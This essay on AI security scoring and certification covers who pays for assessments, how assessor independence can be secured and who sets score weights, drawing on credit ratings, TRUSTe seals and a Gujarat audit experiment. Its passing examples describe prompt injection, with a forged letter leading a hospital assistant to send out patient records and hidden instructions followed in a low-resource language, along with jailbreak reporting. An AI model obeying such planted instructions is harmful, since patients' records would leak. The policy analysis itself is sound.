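For AILuminate's first results, Ghosh and colleagues chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the vendors of greatest public interest. For each other language they planned to cover, they gave priority to the vendor of greatest interest in the country with the most speakers. For French, this was Mistral. They added OLMo, an older open model from a nonprofit, as a control to show how hard the test was, since its developer had done less to make it safe. Companies that sponsored the effort could also choose to be included.

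Popular systems are a sensible place to start, since their faults affect the most people. The paper gives no reason for letting sponsors choose to be included, though a new benchmark needs money and willing participants. Apart from any effect on the assessor's honesty, sponsorship affects access, because a little-known start-up that could not afford to sponsor the benchmark had no listed route into the first results. Sponsors that expected a grade of Poor could also stay out, so the published grades may make sponsors as a group look better than they are.

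Start-ups often build products on another company's model, which makes it harder for them to get a score. RiskRubric and F5's CASI rate models, not the products that small companies build on them. AILuminate treats a product with added instructions as untested, so a start-up can't advertise its model's good grade and has to pay for its own test.

### A score that gives points for money

Cloudflare, a US internet infrastructure company, scores AI products from public documents, so it charges no application fees. Software collects privacy policies, certificates and security pages, and analysts check the results. Each product gets one score out of 5 for the general maturity of the service and another for risks specific to generative AI (Cloudflare, August 2025).

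The first score includes up to 0.8 points for financial stability. A listed company, or a private one that has raised more than $300 million, gets all 0.8. A private company that has raised more than $100 million gets 0.5, one that has raised less gets 0.2, and one in financial distress gets nothing. Cloudflare counts finances because they affect whether a company can keep investing in security and support. It also wants to reduce the risk that a company will cut corners, go bankrupt or suddenly sell user data.

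Cloudflare has a good reason to consider a vendor's financial health. If a hospital's vendor goes bankrupt, nobody may be left to fix flaws discovered later. But money raised is a crude measure of it. A profitable company that never needed investors gets 0.2, while one that has raised $400 million and loses money every month can get 0.8. That 0.6-point gap is as much as Cloudflare awards in total for multi-factor login, single sign-on and up-to-date encryption of connections, at 0.2 points each. A well-funded vendor with none of these defences would tie with a start-up that has all three, if they were otherwise equal.

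Money also raises the scores indirectly. SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security certifications, together add 1.2 points, and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, adds another point. A developer gets a full point for publishing documentation for its own model, while a company that uses someone else's documented model gets half a point. So a listed company could score 5.0 on both scales, while a start-up with equally good defences but little funding, none of the certificates and another company's model could score at most 3.2 and 3.5.

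Cloudflare gives no points for anything a vendor has not published. It calls the result a "confidence score" because it cannot express confidence in practices that nobody outside the vendor can see. By that definition, a low score for the start-up is accurate, because the public has little evidence about its practices. The score becomes a problem when a customer uses the total to decide which applications to allow. At the launch in September, Cloudflare (2025) announced plans to let customers block low-scoring applications automatically. If the hospital blocked everything below 3.5, the start-up's assistant would stop working on its network. A person could look at the points for each criterion and disregard those for funding, but an automatic rule based on the total would still count them.

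### Open models

The developer of an open-weight model has no single deployed system to certify. One hospital may run the model behind a strict filter, a second may retrain it, and a criminal may remove its tendency to refuse. Under AILuminate's rules, a good grade for the first hospital's version would not apply to the second's.

Comparisons with closed models can also mislead. Ghosh and colleagues reached some systems through online services, where developers can add safeguards. They warn that anyone who installs an open system should use all of it, including any safety filter that comes with it. If an assessor compares an open model without filters to a closed service with them, the open model will tend to look worse even if the underlying models are equally good. The open model's developer could submit a reference version with a filter and fixed settings. A hospital that copied this version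 exactly could rely on the result, but many people choose open models because they want to change them.

EU law can move the cost of assessment from the developer to whoever adapts the system. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempts free and open-source AI systems, but not when someone supplies them for a high-risk use. A company or hospital that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its legal "provider" and takes on a provider's duties. The original developer must help with documents and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk use. A small hospital that adapts a free model could therefore be responsible for an assessment it can't afford.

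Buckley and colleagues object that the Act does not exclude open-source developers. Their claim is too broad, but they have a point about high-risk uses, where buyers are most likely to want a certificate.

### Whose language and whose risks

Ghosh and colleagues wrote AILuminate's first standard in American English and to US norms, and wanted one consistent set of rules for every place. They describe the English version as a first step towards French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese. They acknowledge that they did not hold a public comment period, which writers of global policies commonly use to find out what they have missed.

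Translating the prompts would not be enough for many languages. Most languages of Asia and Africa have little digitised text and poor tools for translation or speech recognition, so the AI models that mark the answers may also handle these languages badly. MLCommons asked Masakhane, a grassroots group of African language researchers, to study which African languages are ready for a benchmark.

Good prompts also require local knowledge. MLCommons' main suppliers had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking Indian culture, and they could use machine translation with human revision. MLCommons therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. Tattle produced 1,000 prompts for each of two hazards, hate and sex-related crimes. At that rate, covering all twelve hazards would take 12,000 prompts for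 each new language.

A test in English may not represent all English speakers either. The study of simulated customers that Caban cites also tested agents with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agents did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulated tests predicted results for the former less accurately. The gaps grew with age, and speakers of Indian English showed similar patterns. The study measured how well agents completed shopping tasks, so it doesn't show whether they are easier to attack in these dialects. But it gives assessors reason to check with real speakers before assuming that results in one kind of English apply to others.

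Language gaps matter to every hospital because an attacker can choose the language. If the assistant ignores hidden instructions in English but follows them in Yoruba, an attacker can write the forged letter in Yoruba even if none of the hospital's patients speak it. Testing in Yoruba would protect many English-speaking buyers, but no single buyer has much reason to pay for it.

### Outside researchers

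Independent researchers can find faults that official assessors miss, and they often work for free. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks most developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith. This protection, known as a safe harbour, may not cover jailbreaks, because developers often exclude them from their security reporting programmes.

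In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. To report jailbreaks involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, a researcher must be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

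Developers have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, but that justifies delaying publication by only weeks or months. Anthropic allows more in its separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, though the company doesn't pay for reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for a living and would benefit from easier access, but the programmes' published rules support most of the complaint.

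These restrictions can keep a bad score from becoming public. If a researcher finds that the B-rated assistant forwards patient records, but the researcher has signed an agreement never to discuss it, the vendor can leave the flaw in place and keep advertising the B. The restrictions also affect researchers unequally, because FAR.AI has personal contacts at many developers and a student who finds the same flaw probably has none.

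EU law now protects testers in one narrow area. The 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, but the regulation's introductory text says the ban should not prevent legitimate testing for compliance where national law provides a defence. This text does not override a vendor's terms of use, but a vendor could add a sentence to those terms permitting good-faith testing. This would cost a start-up very little, and it might get some free testing in return.

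### Who can read and use the result

Buyers can't always use published assessment results. New York City requires yearly outside audits for bias in automated hiring tools, and employers have to post the results on their websites. Buckley and colleagues point out that the law does nothing to help people compare systems. Someone comparing the tools of twenty employers would have to find and read twenty separate reports. Cloudflare's scores are easier to compare because anyone with a free account can look them up in one place.

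Acting on a score can also cost money. In Cloudflare's examples from August 2025, ChatGPT's free plan got 1.0 out of 5 for generative AI risks and the enterprise plan got 4.0, partly because OpenAI trained on the free plan's inputs by default but not on the enterprise plan's. A rural clinic could understand these scores and still be unable to afford the better plan. Some free plans did score well, with Google's getting 4.0 and Anthropic's 5.0.

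### Who finally pays

A vendor can try to recover the cost of assessment from its customers. If the start-up has ten customers that pay €100,000 each, it would need another €5,440 from each to cover its first-year fee. A large firm with 10,000 customers would need less than €7 from each. The large firm can therefore keep its prices the same, while the start-up may lose business if it raises its prices by 5.4%. The start-up's owners will probably absorb most of the cost for as long as they can.

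Start-ups may decide not to bid for a contract if certification costs more than the contract would earn. Suppose a hospital contract requires a certificate and would earn a start-up €45,000 a year after its other costs, or €135,000 over three years. With one re-test a year, the certificate costs about €93,000 over the three years, so the contract is worth having. With quarterly re-tests it costs about €161,000, and the start-up would lose about €26,000. Quarterly re-tests give the hospital more recent evidence about the remaining vendors but leave it with fewer to choose from.

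A company that gives up on contracts requiring certification may keep selling to clinics that don't ask for a certificate, often because those clinics have no security staff. Patients at the poorest clinics could then depend on the least-tested systems.

### Should a small vendor get an exception?

None of this justifies the hospital buying an insecure product from a small vendor, because a patient whose records are stolen suffers the same harm whatever the vendor's size. EU law largely follows this principle. PYMNTS's *Not Just for Big Tech* quotes a commentator who lists the reduced fees and simpler forms for small businesses, but adds that "the core requirements are not waived".

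A secure product may lack a certificate because its maker could not afford the test. Suppose 50 of 100 start-ups make secure products, a perfect test exists, and only one in five start-ups can afford it. Ten secure products get certificates. The other 90 products include 40 secure ones, or 44%, so a buyer learns very little from a missing certificate. If nine in ten start-ups could afford the test, 45 products would have certificates, and only 5 of the remaining 55 would be secure, or 9%. A missing certificate would then be a real warning, and a rule against buying uncertified products would shut out 5 companies with secure products instead of 40.

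This calculation assumes that secure and insecure companies are equally likely to be able to pay. That may not fully hold, because a company that can't afford €54,000 for an assessment probably can't afford a security engineer either. A missing certificate would then be more informative than the 44% figure implies. But a company's wealth is still a poor substitute for a test. Grok 4.5 comes from a well-funded company, yet it cost an estimated $58 to break in FAR.AI's tests.

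Buckley and colleagues warn that mandatory licences to develop AI would mainly hold back smaller, independent developers, but they give no figures. A rule that keeps insecure products off the market is supposed to hold some developers back, so even if the warning is right, it counts against licensing only to the extent that those developers' products were secure.

Help for small companies should therefore make it cheaper to prove that a product is secure, without lowering the pass mark. A fee discount clearly does this, and so does a shorter form that requires the same evidence. A quality management system scaled to the company's size is more doubtful, because a smaller system may check less. The hospital's requirements for preventing data theft should depend on how many records the assistant can reach. If the start-up's assistant can read a million records, it should have to meet the same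 minimum standard as a multinational's.

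## Whether assessors can be independent of those they score

Cheaper assessment helps secure start-ups only if insecure ones get worse grades. In many certification schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor that gives a vendor a C may lose the next contract to a rival that would have given it a B.

### Money, access and judgement

An assessor is financially independent if its income does not depend on the grades it gives. It has independent access if it can examine whatever it needs without the vendor's permission, and independent judgement if it chooses its own tests, reaches its own conclusions and can publish them even if the vendor objects.

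An assessor can have one of these without the others. A university laboratory with a public grant could test the hospital's assistant through an ordinary customer account. The vendor could not buy a better grade, but the laboratory would see only what customers see, and might never learn that anyone on the vendor's staff can read patient records. A commercial auditor could have full access to the vendor's servers but depend on the vendor for next year's work. A government inspector could have a salary and a legal right of entry, but a minister could still press the inspector to be lenient with a national champion.

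Developers can also influence a tester's judgement by controlling access. If a tester needs a developer's cooperation to see anything important, the developer can punish a harsh report by refusing access next time, even if it has never paid the tester.

### Ratings paid for by the rated

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. An agency stricter than its competitors will tend to lose customers. This pressure can inflate ratings without anyone lying, because an analyst who could defend either of two assumptions can pick the more generous one. AI assessors have similar freedom, since one judgement about defences can move a flaw's AIVSS score from Critical to Medium.

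*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of biased credit ratings. Griffin and Tang studied collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), bundles of debt sold to investors in slices, which agencies rated in large numbers before the 2008 financial crisis. They compared one agency's ratings team with its surveillance team, which was further from the business side. The surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

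The results of both studies fit the view that fees influence ratings, though neither study was an experiment and the two teams or agencies compared may have differed in other ways. The second result is hard to explain by a difference in method alone, because such a difference should not grow with the fees at stake.

Reforms have mostly let the parties being assessed keep choosing and paying their assessors. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies had to charge for ratings upfront. This makes it harder for a borrower to withhold payment until it has seen the grade, but the borrower still chooses who rates its next bond. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

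### Trust seals and the websites that wanted them

Lax certification can do harm even if the assessor follows its rules honestly, because the rules affect who seeks certification. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best known came from TRUSTe, which charged certified sites up to $7,999 a year and relied largely on the sites' own descriptions of their practices.

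Edelman assessed which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages it received. It also installed the programs sites offered and scanned for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without one. An address given to one certified site, Maxmoolah.com, received 485 emails a week from many different senders.

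The explanation is adverse selection, in which the people keenest to accept an offer are the ones it suits least. A site with a good name gains little from a seal, while a dubious site may gain customers who would otherwise stay away. If both can get the seal easily, the dubious site has more reason to apply. Edelman shows that a seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

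In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A well-informed visitor should therefore have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

When an early version of the study appeared, TRUSTe (2006) rejected its conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a site can improve and still be worse than average. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and its rules did not forbid everything that SiteAdvisor penalised. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. The objection still weakens the study as evidence about TRUSTe's honesty, though not about the seal's value to visitors.

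A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, seems to have done better. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although none of Edelman's regression estimates for it was statistically significant. BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail, which led to a backlog, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

The same selection could affect a voluntary AI security certificate. A vendor whose product has a bad reputation has the most to gain from a certificate, so an easy test would attract weak products. A test that weak products usually fail would discourage their vendors from paying for it. If every buyer required the certificate, all vendors would have to apply and this selection would mostly disappear. An easy test would still pass weak products, however.

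### An experiment with honest auditors

The best evidence on how to fix assessors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm they hire and pay. Auditors visit in three seasons, measure pollution in the plant's water and air, and send a report to the state regulator.

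The system already had strict rules on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

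Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, about half of which they assigned at random to a new system with these features:

- Random assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- Central payment: auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
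- Back-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. The table compares the two groups. Its first two rows count readings of soot and dust from boilers that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, where a false report would attract little attention.

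| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the first two rows show.

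Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system. The result therefore cannot be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

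The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

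The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, for instance, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

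### From smokestacks to language models

The experiment shows that the same firms can report much more honestly when someone other than the company they assess chooses them, pays them and checks their work. There is no obvious reason why firms that test AI would be different. Even occasional checks can deter an assessor that often falsifies reports. If it falsifies 15 reports a year and each has an independent 20% chance of being back-checked, the chance that none is checked is about 4% (0.8^15 ≈ 0.035).

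The checks themselves are much harder to copy for AI systems. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar results, so a large and consistent gap suggests that one of them is cheating or careless. But two teams that attack the same AI assistant may find different weaknesses because one was more skilled or luckier. A back-checker could repeat the first team's prompts on a saved copy of the product, which would expose invented results but not an assessor that had chosen easy prompts. Paying a bonus for agreement could make easy prompts more common, because two teams that run the same old list of jailbreaks will agree almost perfectly.

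A back-check of AI security should therefore include new attacks. The first assessor should be judged by whether a competent tester ought to have found what the second one found. Deciding that takes experts, who would need to be independent too.

Random assignment also needs an authority to enforce it. Gujarat's regulator could have a plant's electricity cut off, yet in each year of the experiment about 30% of the plants submitted no audit. In a voluntary AI scheme, a vendor assigned a strict assessor could leave. The hospital's vendor would have a reason to stay only if hospitals or regulators required a grade from that scheme.

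The supply of assessors also matters. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the study's first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Far fewer organisations can mount a serious attack on a leading AI model, so a random draw might select an unqualified tester or the vendor's direct competitor. Complicated products also take time to learn, and in such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. This saves effort but gives auditors and the companies they assess more time to become friendly.

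### Scores from companies that sell security

Some publishers of AI security scores don't charge the vendors they rate, but have another commercial interest. F5 recommends its CASI and agent scores for choosing models and reviewing vendors. The leader of a team that develops AI security products wrote that advice with a product marketing manager for AI security. Adversa AI rates agents and also sells security for them. Cloudflare planned to let customers of its security service block applications with low scores.

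This conflict of interest probably has the opposite effect from the one in credit ratings. A company that sells protection benefits if buyers believe that AI models are dangerous without it, so it has a reason to score them harshly. It also has a reason to measure the weaknesses that its own product fixes and ignore the rest. If the hospital's vendor is also a customer of the publisher, the publisher has a reason to be lenient as well.

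None of this shows that the published figures are wrong. Companies that defend AI systems see real attacks and employ people who understand them, so excluding these companies from assessment would remove much of the available expertise. Their rankings may also be more reliable than their claims about how unsafe models are in general, because a publisher that exaggerates every model's weakness can still put the models in the right order. Buyers have more reason to be careful with a claim such as "most models are unsafe without extra protection" when it comes from a company that sells the protection.

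A nonprofit publisher avoids some of these incentives but still needs money. Reavis (2025), in *RiskRubric*, describes how the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme collects evidence and points to a published account of its method, but does not say who pays for the testing. The published method helps outsiders check the grades, but they cannot tell from it whether a sponsor influenced the choice of tests.

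### Access on the developer's terms

An assessor with no financial ties to a developer may still depend on it for information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies use only public information and products. Developers that share more usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. OpenAI had this kind of influence over METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

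A developer has legitimate reasons for some of these limits. Details of its defences could help attackers, and a tester could leak customers' data. But an outsider often cannot tell whether the developer removed a passage to protect a secret or to hide an embarrassment.

Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much they depend on what the company tells the assessor. They consider the lowest of their four levels the best of current practice, and even there the assessor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, the assessor could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from more auditing, although this finding does not reflect well on their own field.

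The shortage of skilled testers also limits independence. The people best able to attack a leading model often work for its developer, used to, or would like to. A tester who hopes to work there may hesitate to write a damaging report, even if the assessor is financially independent. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in both directions. These would reduce the conflict but also shrink an already small pool of testers.

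### The UK's attempt to build a profession

In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for companies that check other firms' AI systems. The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, but independent assessors make up a relatively small part of that market.

*Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025), a summary of the roadmap by the technology trade association techUK, lists the main problems. Buyers cannot easily judge the quality of an assessor's work. Assessors struggle to find staff with knowledge of law, ethics and standards as well as technical knowledge, and have to train auditors themselves. Firms withhold information because they fear for their commercial secrets, don't know what the assessor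 needs, or don't realise that their systems pose a risk.

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025). Certifying or registering individual professionals would show buyers who is qualified, but a regulated professional body might be premature in a young field. Certifying particular processes, such as a bias audit, would be quicker but costly for small assessors. Accrediting firms would check their competence and impartiality, but there are few technical standards to accredit them against.

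Progress has been slow. In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the government launched a consortium to develop the profession, for an initial period of one year. Its tasks include a skills framework, a list of the information that assessors need and a voluntary code of ethics that covers independence, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that all three were still in progress in September 2026 and that no professional body yet existed to uphold standards. An £11 million innovation fund, due to take applications in the spring, was only then opening. The government had also launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which could help make results from different assessors comparable.

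This work may well improve competence and access. But none of the roadmap's four immediate actions (the consortium, the skills framework, the work on access and the fund) changes who chooses or pays the assessor. Gujarat's auditors were already qualified and certified, and could lose their certification, yet 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance, and a voluntary code is weaker than the rules they worked under. The consortium also includes BSI, which sells AI assessments. Its experience is useful, but it has a commercial interest in the requirements set for the new profession.

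### How fast a bad score would come to light

The usual defence of assessors paid by vendors is that they depend on their reputation. An assessor that gives Bs to insecure products will eventually look foolish, and its grades will lose their value. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy seemed able to charge more.

But a reputation for leniency can also attract customers. Hospitals want a strict assessor, but vendors do the hiring, and a vendor with a weak product wants a lenient one. Strictness wins business only if hospitals notice who issued each certificate and discount those from lenient assessors. The history of the website certifier TRUSTe suggests that this can take a long time. One of its founding organisations told US regulators in 1999 that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation, and in 2002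 a co-founder publicly complained that TRUSTe lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. Yet TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, up from 1,467 in January 2000. Over those six years, the untrustworthy share of its members rose from 1.8% to 3.4%, judging past members by their later behaviour.

Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly and others never learn, so a seal can stay trusted for years because of its first members' good reputation. A security score could stay trusted even longer, because people notice spam within days but may not notice a weak defence until somebody attacks it.

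Suppose an assessor wrongly gives a B to an assistant that has a 30% chance each year of causing a data theft at any hospital that uses it. The hospital notices half of such thefts, half of those become public, and in half of the public cases somebody shows that the assessor should have found the weakness. The chance that a theft at any one hospital exposes the assessor's mistake in a given year is under 4% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the thefts are independent, the chance rises to about 17% when five hospitals use the assistant and about 98% when a hundred do. Reputation should therefore be a much stronger check on assessors of popular products than on assessors of specialised ones.

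Whether a 17% risk deters the assessor depends on how much it could lose. If the vendor's business is worth €20,000 a year and a scandal would cost the assessor €1 million, the expected loss is about €170,000, far more than the business is worth. For a new assessor with only €100,000 to lose, the expected loss is about €17,000, so leniency is slightly more profitable. By this reasoning, large, established assessors should be less likely to be lenient, but Duflo and colleagues point out that recent US history suggests even very concentrated markets do not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

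Buyers could also compare assessors by how often their certified products suffer breaches, but that would be slow. If 1% of one assessor's products and 2% of another's had a known breach each year, a study would need to follow about 2,300 products from each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An assessor with 100 certified products would take 23 years to build up that much data.

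Retesting is much faster. Edelman used software that had already tried the sites, rather than waiting for visitors to complain. Suppose 5% of a careful assessor's B-rated products fail an independent retest, and 30% of a careless one's do. Retesting 30 products from each would find one or two failures for the careful assessor and about nine for the careless one, possibly within weeks. The retesters would need permission to attack the products, which most AI developers' usage policies currently deny them.

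## What inclusive governance of a security score would require

Developers decide who may retest their products, supply much of the evidence behind a score and sometimes help write its rules, while the patients whose records the hospital's assistant handles have no say. A more inclusive scheme would give them one, but that can mean anything from an email address for comments to a vote.

### Four powers

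People are included in the governance of a score to the extent that they have these powers:

- Setting the test: deciding what the assessor measures, how much each result counts and where the floors lie.
- Seeing the evidence: reading enough of the results and methods to judge whether the grade is sound.
- Challenging a score: making someone other than the original assessor reconsider a grade that looks too low or too high.
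- Receiving compensation: getting paid for work that improves the score, such as finding a flaw, and getting redress when a wrong grade leads to harm.

Consultation alone gives people none of these. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which draws on US urban programmes, puts consultation on the middle rungs and calls them tokenism, because officials can listen politely and then do what they had planned. The upper rungs, from partnership to citizen control, give people power over the decision.

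Most invitations to help shape AI security scores offer some influence but little decision-making power. MLCommons (2026) invites researchers, developers and practitioners into open working groups, where they can propose jailbreaks, improve the testing software and curate data. This gives them real influence over the test's contents, but setting the weights is not among the listed contributions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse", but such discourse does not necessarily give anyone outside the industry a vote.

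Having a vote may not give a group any influence. For example, a nine-member panel that sets the score's weights might have five seats for vendors, two for buyers and one each for researchers and patients. Under simple majority rule, vendors who vote together always win, and the patients' member can't affect the result. If a change needs six votes, the vendors need an ally, and the other four members can block them if they vote together. But those four would also need two vendors to change anything, so whoever wrote the first set of weights keeps a large advantage.

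### One weight and the people it affects

Suppose a score combines only jailbreak resistance and protection against data theft, and the panel has to choose the weight *w* for data theft. A large developer's assistant gets 95 out of 100 on jailbreaks and 60 on data theft. A start-up's assistant has weaker filters but can open only one patient's record at a time, and it gets 65 and 90. The large developer's score is 95 − 35*w* and the start-up's is 65 + 25*w*.

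| Weight on data theft | Large developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 84.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.7 | 70.5 | 82.5 |

With a pass mark of 80, a weight of 0.3 shuts out the start-up and a weight of 0.7 shuts out the large developer. If the panel splits the difference at 0.5, both fail. The interests behind the choice might look like this:

- The large developer wants a low weight, because it has already paid for filters that protect all its products.
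- The start-up wants a high weight, because limiting access to records costs it very little.
- The hospital has to answer for stolen records, so it leans towards a high weight, but it also wants several vendors to compete on price.
- Doctors and clerks use the assistant all day. They may dislike a high weight if the vendor responds by making them approve every message.
- Patients want the highest weight of all. People elsewhere, whom a criminal might attack with help from a jailbroken assistant, want the opposite, although they too are affected without being users.
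- Researchers can test jailbreaks through an ordinary account, but a data theft test needs a mock hospital with invented patients. They may prefer to give more weight to results they can check.
- A regulator may want one weight for hospitals, banks and shops, because it is easier to enforce.

These interests are plausible but do not come from a survey, and people within each group will disagree. Still, no weight satisfies all of these interests, and longer consultation would not produce one that does.

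### Floors and who sets them

With a minimum score of 80 on data theft, the large developer's assistant fails however heavily data theft is weighted, so patients no longer have to win the argument about weights. Saparning's proposed licence to operate sets a minimum score for each of its five measurements. The licence applies to a deployment, which includes the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, its shutdown controls and its intended use. A deployment can be approved, refused, or approved with conditions such as a human veto. Each certificate states its scope and expiry date.

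The proposal is the work of one engineer, and its scales need correcting. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, yet the rule requires that score to be at or above a threshold, so as written, a more dangerous system would pass more easily. The scale is presumably meant to run the other way, but a regulator would have to fix this before turning the formula into software.

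Floors are also political choices, which is a more basic objection. Each jurisdiction would set its own thresholds, and the choice between 60 and 80 decides whether the large developer may sell to hospitals. The groups that disagreed about weights would also disagree about floors. Saparning also calls for storing the evidence so that nobody can alter it undetected. Such storage helps a court but doesn't show that the assessor collected the right evidence.

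FAR.AI, the nonprofit tester behind the leaderboard of four models, drafted its own minimum standard. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defences that developers already run. This makes it hard for any developer to call the standard impossible to meet, but it also excludes any defence that no developer has adopted, even one that patients might want.

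### Levels of assurance

An assessor can also state how thoroughly it was able to check. Brundage and colleagues propose using their four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, to do this. At level 1, which they recommend as a starting point, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, the auditor sees more private information and examines the company as a whole.

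This would help the hospital, because a B from a level 2 audit deserves more trust than a B from a level 1 audit. But buyers can misread the assurance level too. A company with poor security could open its files to auditors, receive a highly critical level 2 report and still print "Assurance Level 2" in its brochure. The levels are also meant for developers no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a start-up that builds on someone else's model would have no level to show.

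The paper lists 28 affiliations, including universities, research institutes, testing organisations and an AI insurer, but no hospital, patient group or consumer organisation. Its plan gives outsiders a similarly limited role. Audited companies get structured opportunities to correct factual errors, while outsiders may get only a summarised or redacted report. The plan does include a check on auditors, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

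### A different answer for each organisation

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute introduced Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) in 2019 as an alternative to ranking software flaws by a common number, the CVSS score. An organisation answers a few questions about a flaw, such as whether attackers are already using it, how exposed the affected system is and how much harm an attack would do. The answers lead through a decision tree to an action, ranging from deferring the repair to making it immediately. The company that makes the software uses a different tree from the organisation that runs it.

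Suppose a researcher shows that a forged letter can make the hospital's assistant send out records. The hospital receives letters from strangers and holds sensitive data, so its decision tree would probably end in "act immediately", and it would block outgoing messages that day. A university department that uses the same assistant to sort conference mail might reach "fix at the next scheduled update". Both decisions can be right, but a single severity score of 8 would hide the difference.

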